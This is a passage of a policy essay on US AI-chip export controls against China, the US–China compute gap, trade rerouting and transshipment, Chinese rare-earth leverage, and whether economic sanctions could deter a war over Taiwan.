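Nvidia soon began selling China versions of its best chips with connections slow enough to pass the data-exchange test in the October 2022 controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, an October 2023 update closed the main loopholes for AI chips, but the controls were still failing to slow Chinese chipmaking. On December 2, 2024, the Biden administration added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors quickly enough to keep them busy, and revised the list of restricted machines, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.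 The last big Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have restricted AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In August 2025 Washington decided to let Nvidia and AMD export a range of AI chips to China in return for a 15 percent payment to the US government. CNAS's *Export Controls* (2025) discusses this decision. In 2026 Washington licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800 on the performance scale of the 2022 rules, more than three times their threshold of 4,800.

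Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached mainland China. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Their US licences were understood to cover up to 100,000 each, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. That was 30 times the two companies' combined total in August. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds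 import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes the 600,000 figure to two people familiar with the matter.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries without importing any. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and BIS (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, presented it as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the main changes:

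- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million points of computing performance to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The points are those of the 2022 scale, so the limit is equal to about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.
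- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand need a licence, with an exception for customers that have US headquarters.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally repealed.

Days later the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian organisations, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. While Congress was moving to tighten the chip curbs further, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of them, "We just need them enforced" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*).

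### Enforce harder or sell more

People who want stricter controls have a good explanation for Huawei's phone. Testimony in FAI's *Export Control Loopholes* attributes much of China's recent progress in advanced chipmaking to large gaps in the equipment rules, so the remedy is to close those gaps. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls are working. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* adds the most urgent argument, which it associates with the AI company Anthropic and with many China hawks. On this view, if AI systems can soon build their own successors, the American lead in compute matters most in the next few months or years, and the US could risk slowing down for safety only if China were slowed down too.

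This position may be impossible to disprove. A supporter could say that the controls are working if China falls behind, and that they were too weak if it catches up. Testing it requires a forecast that could turn out to be wrong, such as how many AI chips China will make in a given year.

The opposing case is that the controls push Chinese customers toward Chinese suppliers. Beijing spent decades pressing its companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were generally better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how the controls changed this by giving buyers reason to fear losing their foreign suppliers. Reynolds warned in 2022 that Chinese factories, which preferred the best foreign equipment, would buy from Chinese toolmakers if they lost access to it, and that this money would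 pay for better Chinese tools. The lost sales would also hurt American firms. China was the largest market for the US equipment makers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, and CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that falling sales reduce what US firms can invest in the next generation. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, wanted to keep China dependent on American compute.

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* answers that Beijing wants both American chips now and its own industry later, so selling it chips does not make it dependent. The chips stuck in Hong Kong are an even worse sign for the plan to keep China dependent through sales, because Beijing turned down much of the supply. Supporters of chip sales may still be right that Beijing would have been less wary of American chips had Washington never cut them off. But even if the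 controls helped create that distrust, relaxing them will not necessarily remove it.

*Full Stack* supports the hawks' view that the controls limit Chinese compute, while Chan's summary supports the sellers' view that sanctions are driving China to build alternatives. The open questions are how soon those alternatives will be available and how much the lost compute sets China back in the meantime.

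### How fast China can replace foreign machines

Huawei's phone chip is poor evidence that China can replace foreign chipmaking equipment, since SMIC made it largely with imported tools. China does have serious toolmakers, including AMEC and Naura. CSIS wrote after the phone came out that Beijing had reportedly put both at the centre of a new self-reliance programme in March 2023, alongside Huawei and SMIC. Lithography is harder. Reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, which McGuire discusses in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. ASML delivered its first demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. China may be quicker because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have worked on it, but a prototype alone is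 little evidence of when a factory could rely on such a machine.

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how much the pace matters. The table gives compute installed in the United States as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to China and let it rent from US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
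| Enforce strictly and withdraw the H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These are projections, and the range from 5 to 17 shows how uncertain outside estimates of Chinese production are. They can still be used to test the self-reliance argument. If strict controls push China onto the strong path and selling chips would keep it on the weak one, the gap in 2030 is five times under either policy, but strict controls give the US a much bigger lead in 2027. On compute alone, the self-reliance argument therefore does not show that selling is better, at least up to 2030. For the argument to succeed, either Chinese output would have to grow faster than in Rhodium's strong case, or the argument would have to rest on the revenue American companies lose, which the multiples leave out.

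### How much compute decides

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 within a few percent of the leading American ones at the time, at roughly a tenth of the price to use. That is a smaller difference than a sixfold or sevenfold gap in compute would suggest, and it is good evidence that clever engineering can make up for many missing chips. It is weaker evidence that Chinese models are equal, because a few percent on a nearly solved test can hide a large difference on harder work, and American companies have released new models since.

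The behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that the shortage of computing power still constrains them. DeepSeek, which made its name with efficient models, had long avoided outside capital. By 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund, and it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. According to War on the Rocks, it favoured state-backed investors who could provide computing power over those who could offer only money. Efficiency does not appear to have removed its need for more compute.

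Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, so a shortage limits how many customers they can serve and how many experiments their researchers can try. This may be tolerable for the applications that Beijing cares about most. It would be much less tolerable if AI came to do most AI research, because chips would then do the work of researchers, and a twelvefold gap in compute would start to resemble a twelvefold gap in research staff. Rhodium Group leaves open whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether the effects would build up gradually. The forecast of a "close second" in *Full Stack* is much safer if the effects are gradual.

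## Trade dependence, sanctions and a crisis over Taiwan

Chips are a small part of US-China trade, and the rest of that trade held up well for years. In 2022, the year of the October chip rules, goods trade between the two countries reached a record $690.6 billion. Decoupling, the reduction of their trade, investment and technology ties, was hard to see in that total. In February 2023, ChinaFile asked DiPippo and other specialists whether trade would stay that high.

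Before the first trade war began, China's economy grew faster than its exports to the United States, which fell from 7 percent of China's GDP in early 2007 to about 3 percent by late 2016. DiPippo and colleagues collected these figures for RAND's *Testing Self-Reliance* (2025).

By April 11, 2025, President Trump's new tariffs and China's retaliation came close to a trade embargo, which the two governments called off in Geneva on May 12. Chinese sales to the United States did not recover, and Fortune (2025) reported that shipments in September were 27 percent lower than a year earlier. The US share of China's exports fell from 15 percent to 10 percent, according to The Economist's *China exports surge as Trump’s Fortress North America tariffs push trade*. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) judged that economic relations had stabilised by March 2026.

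DiPippo and colleagues thought China could bear the loss of the American market. They cited private-sector estimates that a lasting two-way embargo would cut China's GDP by about 2.5 percent and eliminate up to 16 million jobs, roughly 2 percent of the total. New property sales had already dropped from 16 percent of GDP in mid-2021 to 5 percent. The property slump was almost certainly the bigger shock, although sales and output aren't directly comparable. DiPippo and colleagues worried more about the timing, since an embargo would hit when demand was already weak and Beijing had less room to pay for stimulus.

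China's goods surplus with the United States fell from 2.2 percent of GDP in 2021 to 1.9 percent by early 2025, but its surplus with the rest of the world rose from 1.6 to 3.8 percent, so China was not withdrawing from trade in general.

### Where the lost exports went

In his 2025 China Leadership Monitor article *Changing Course in a Storm*, DiPippo estimated that Chinese exporters had found new markets for about 80 percent of the sales they lost in the United States. He explained the method on a Trivium China podcast, *China’s Economy Is Strong and Weak at the Same Time*. For each product, as defined by international six-digit customs codes, he compared the fall in China's exports to the United States from April to July 2025 with the rise in its exports to other regions. He then checked whether US imports of the same product from those regions had also risen, which might mean that the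 Chinese goods were still reaching the United States through other countries, a practice known as transshipment.

Suppose Chinese exports of one type of laptop to the United States fall by $10 billion, while exports to Vietnam rise by $6 billion. Exporters would have redirected up to $6 billion worth to Vietnam. If US imports of that type from Vietnam rise by $2 billion, at most $2 billion worth of the redirected laptops went on to the United States.

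DiPippo found that about 20 percent of the redirected trade could be transshipment. For every $100 in lost sales to the United States, exporters redirected about $80 to other countries, and up to $16 of that may still have reached the United States. The possible transshipment share was much higher for goods redirected to Southeast Asia, at 63 percent.

In a July 2025 post, DiPippo had also estimated that at most 34 percent of the second-quarter rise in China's exports to Southeast Asia could be trade diverted from the United States. This is a share of all the growth in exports to the region, whereas the 63 percent is a share of the diverted goods alone. Multiplying the two suggests that up to a fifth of the growth could have been heading for the United States, though the estimates cover slightly different periods.

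Others saw far more transshipment. In data up to May 2025 analysed by Brookings, another Washington think tank, the fall in China's trade surplus with the United States was fully offset by a rise in its surplus with other countries. Brookings argued that demand in those countries was unlikely to have jumped, so China was probably making heavy use of transshipment. DiPippo's evidence is better on this point because he looked for the goods arriving in America. He also attributed the extra demand to Chinese exporters cutting their prices until the goods sold.

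His claim that 20 percent is an upper limit is less secure. If China ships screens and circuit boards to Vietnam and a factory there assembles them into laptops, the test misses them because the laptops enter the United States under different codes from the parts that left China. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) lists light assembly and component integration as channels for rerouting Chinese goods, though it concedes that the trade data do not show that all the displaced trade was illegal transshipment. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Washington’s $70 Billion in Lost Protection* also uses six-digit data, for 17 trading partners, but treats the rerouting as a serious loss of tariff protection. The dispute is partly about whether a laptop assembled in Vietnam from Chinese parts should count as Vietnamese.

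It was also unclear whether the new sales would last. DiPippo warned that some goods might be piling up in warehouses and that exporters' margins were probably very thin. A former Chinese commerce official, quoted in MNI's *China's Transshipment Strategy Unsustainable* (2025), doubted that Southeast Asia, with a GDP per person under $8,000, could keep absorbing the surge. But China's total exports were still up 8.3 percent in September, and DiPippo said he grew more confident each month that the demand was real.

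### Beijing's own chokepoints

China gets more leverage over the United States from its exports than from its imports. To measure this, DiPippo and colleagues at RAND looked for products where one country supplies more than half of the other's imports but sends less than half of its own exports there. The buyer has few other sources for these products, while the seller has plenty of other customers. About 40 percent of China's exports to the United States in 2024, worth roughly $210 billion, met this test, including smartphones, laptops and lithium-ion batteries. Only 12 percent of American exports to China did, worth roughly $20 billion.

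However, a count by value misses some of the products that matter most in a crisis because they are cheap. Rare earths, for example, are metals used in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines, consumer electronics and weapons. The magnets add little to the price of a car, but a carmaker cannot finish the car without them.

In March 2025, Beijing retaliated against US tariffs of 20 percent by putting tariffs on farm goods and penalising 25 American companies, but it did not restrict any specific product. DiPippo called the response less than proportional. After the much larger US tariffs in April, Beijing used its chokepoint on rare earths and magnets by imposing export controls. It promised in Geneva to resume shipments, but export controls remained the main dispute until the two sides agreed on a new framework in London on June 10.

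On October 9, three days before DiPippo's post about Beijing copying the American economic-security toolkit, China's Commerce Ministry announced a much more ambitious measure: foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods made outside China if these contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The measure closely resembled the foreign direct product rule that Washington uses for chips. Beijing suspended it after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month. Washington in turn suspended a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

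This exchange shows that chip controls now carry wider risks for Washington. In 2022 the harm was mostly lost sales for American chip and equipment firms. Now a new control may also deprive carmakers and arms manufacturers of magnets, and those industries have no stake in the chip trade but can lobby against the control. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025) described bans on advanced chips as having become a bargaining tool in wider trade talks.

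Using a chokepoint also encourages the other side to replace it, as the chip controls did in China. The threat to cut off rare earths should therefore weaken as mines and magnet factories open elsewhere, though that will take years. Meanwhile, China depends on some American products. A draft list of exemptions from its retaliatory tariffs covered nearly 30 percent of its imports from the United States, including chips, chipmaking equipment and jet engines. DiPippo and colleagues considered China's reliance on American software more acute than its need for the American market. They expected a fight over export controls to cause "narrower but deeper pain on both sides" than one over tariffs.

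They also concluded that economic brinkmanship depends less on the amount of pain than on political willingness to endure it. Any plan to prevent a war over Taiwan by economic means faces the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

### Lessons from the sanctions on Russia

*Deterrence First* (2022), which DiPippo wrote alone for CSIS, sorts the sanctions on Russia by purpose. Western governments first threatened sanctions to deter an invasion of Ukraine. When that failed, they tried to destabilise Russia's financial system, but capital controls and continued energy exports steadied the rouble. They then turned to weakening Russia's ability to fight, which had some early success, as Russia was reportedly struggling to build tanks without imported parts.

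Wearing down an army takes time, which Ukraine had because weapons kept arriving overland. Taiwan is an island that Chinese ships and aircraft could blockade, so sanctions would have to stop China's war effort almost unaided. DiPippo thought it implausible that they could. That left deterrence as the only sensible purpose of sanctions on China, although sanctions had clearly failed to deter Russia.

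DiPippo did not consider that failure a fair test of sanctions threats, because Western governments had threatened weaker sanctions before the invasion than they imposed after it. Some had not believed that President Putin would invade, they probably expected Ukraine to lose quickly, and they had not foreseen the public outrage. They also feared hurting their own economies. DiPippo thought it at least plausible that a stronger threat would have influenced Putin.

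DiPippo and his then colleague Jude Blanchette gave a less hopeful account in CSIS's *Sunk Costs* (2023). Putin's officials had reportedly forecast worse economic damage than Russia suffered, but he invaded Ukraine anyway because he expected a quick victory. If so, a stronger economic threat might have made little difference, because his main mistake was misjudging the war.

### What a war would cost

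In *“Reunification” with Taiwan through Force Would Be a Pyrrhic Victory for China*, published by CSIS in November 2022, Blanchette and DiPippo examined what China would lose even if it took Taiwan by force. They assumed that Taiwan would resist, that US forces would intervene but fail to stop the invasion, that nobody would use nuclear weapons and that Washington would organise a coalition of rich countries against China.

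Before the attack, investors would sell Chinese assets while most companies waited. Once fighting began, commercial shipping near Taiwan would collapse. The three provinces closest to the island produce 22 percent of China's GDP. If all of China's trade stopped, the world would lose $2.6 trillion of value added, or 3 percent of its GDP, before any knock-on effects. Blanchette and DiPippo also cite a 2016 RAND estimate that a year of war would cut China's GDP by 25 to 35 percent and America's by 5 to 10 percent.

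After the war China would hold a damaged island with a hostile population, and could face sanctions for months or years. It would not gain a working chip industry. TSMC depends on foreign designs and machines, which other governments would probably withhold, and on engineers who might have fled or might refuse to work. Even if a factory survived undamaged, Beijing would get only a "snapshot" of a fast-moving technology. China would also lose its largest source of imported chips for electronics, as roughly 60 percent of Taiwan's chip exports went there.

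In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost of a crisis over Taiwan in *Xi, Biden and a $10t. cost of war over Taiwan* (Welch, Leonard and colleagues, 2024). DiPippo is listed fourth of its five authors. The same analysis appeared in The Day as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. It considers two scenarios, a year-long blockade and a war that draws in the United States, and estimates the cost of the war at about $10 trillion.

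| Loss of GDP | War | Blockade, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| World | 10.2% | 5% |

Missing chips account for the largest part of the loss everywhere except perhaps Taiwan, where the war figure is based on damage in comparable recent conflicts. In a blockade, the world loses all of Taiwan's chips. In the model, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics then falls by 60 percent, and production of cars and home electronics, which use older chips, falls by 35 percent. In a war, supplies from South Korea, Japan and China shrink too, and the declines rise to 85 and 62 percent respectively. Trade barriers and a financial panic add to the loss.

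Welch and colleagues stress how uncertain this is. Their model reduces output in line with the supply of chips, so it does not account for manufacturers finding substitutes or running down stocks. But if all production that uses these chips stopped, the world would lose 14 percent of GDP instead of 10.2 percent. The supply-chain data are from 2018, before the boom in AI data centres. The war scenario assumes that Washington persuades its allies to impose severe sanctions.

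The published totals combine the effects of sanctions, lost chips and blocked shipping. Separating them matters for deterrence because, as Blanchette and DiPippo write in *Sunk Costs*, "the military conflict would itself act as the sanction", and China would suffer much of the loss even if no Western government responded.

### Whether sanctions could deter Beijing

Sanctions can prevent a war only if Beijing believes that other governments will impose them. They must also do China more harm than it is willing to accept for Taiwan, and the governments imposing them must be able to withstand the harm at home.

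Blanchette and DiPippo think Beijing already expects some kind of sanctions, since Chinese analysts predict them in any Taiwan crisis. That expectation helps to keep the peace in normal times, but it means that new threats would add little once a crisis begins. If Beijing sees an 80 percent chance of sanctions that would cost 5 percent of GDP, its expected loss is already 4 percent, and a threat that removed all doubt would add only one more point. To change Beijing's mind, the sanctions would have to be earlier or harsher than it expected, and early sanctions are the hardest to agree on. Allies might accuse Washington of starting the economic crisis it was warning about, especially if China began with an ambiguous move such as a partial quarantine of the island.

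The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) recommends preparing sanctions and threatening to use them well before a crisis. DiPippo's advice shifted between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 he urged allies to agree on red lines and to state the economic consequences clearly if a crisis came. In 2023 he and Blanchette doubted that any leader would commit firmly to such plans. They advised allies to signal that they were coordinating, but not to reveal too many details, which Beijing could use to prepare. The later advice seems more realistic, though a vague threat is easier to dismiss.

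Even if Beijing believes a threat of sanctions, the threat may not deter it. Hybrid CoE (2024), a European centre that studies hybrid threats, argues that authoritarian governments are harder to deter. CNAS's *No Winners in This Game* (2023) warns that the United States can no longer assume that China's economic interests will override its nationalist impulses. DiPippo largely agrees, having drawn the same lesson from Ukraine. He and Blanchette add that once fighting had begun, Xi might see failure to win as the greatest danger to his own power. They conclude that sanctions would do little without a credible military threat.

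The trade war tested only the loss of one market, though it is sometimes taken as proof that China could withstand sanctions. Chinese exporters replaced American buyers because other countries stayed open, and Europe was among the main destinations for the redirected goods. The G7 countries together took 41 percent of China's exports in 2021. If they all closed their markets, the 80 percent replacement rate would not indicate how much of its lost trade China could replace. The evidence from 2025 is therefore a strong argument against sanctions by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against sanctions by a broad coalition.

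China's own leverage matters most against a coalition. Xi said in 2020 that tightening foreign supply chains' dependence on China would create a "deterrent capability" against countries that might cut it off, and RAND's *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook* calls this approach deterrence by dependence. In the Bloomberg war scenario, the United States loses 6.7 percent of GDP and China loses about two and a half times that share. But the American government has to answer to voters, and allies such as South Korea and Japan would be among the hardest hit. Blanchette and DiPippo acknowledge that publicising these costs "cuts both ways", because some governments will treat them as a reason to avoid provoking Beijing, or even to press Taiwan to surrender.

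Some analysts want to improve the balance before a crisis. CSIS's *Constricting the Means of Production* is more hopeful than DiPippo's work. It points out that Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan dominate the market for many kinds of precision equipment that China imports and could threaten to withhold it. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, proposes restricting the machines and components that China needs to make even 28-nanometre chips. China would then have to keep importing finished chips, and its leaders would be less sure of surviving a cutoff if they attacked Taiwan.

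Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, is right that a country can only threaten to withhold what it still sells. Washington can therefore threaten to cut off the ordinary chips that China still buys, but not the AI chips it already bans. But his plan gives up equipment sales now to gain leverage later, which would push China to build its own machines sooner. Since 2025, Beijing has also been able to respond to such restrictions by withholding rare earths, and it could do so long before any crisis over Taiwan.
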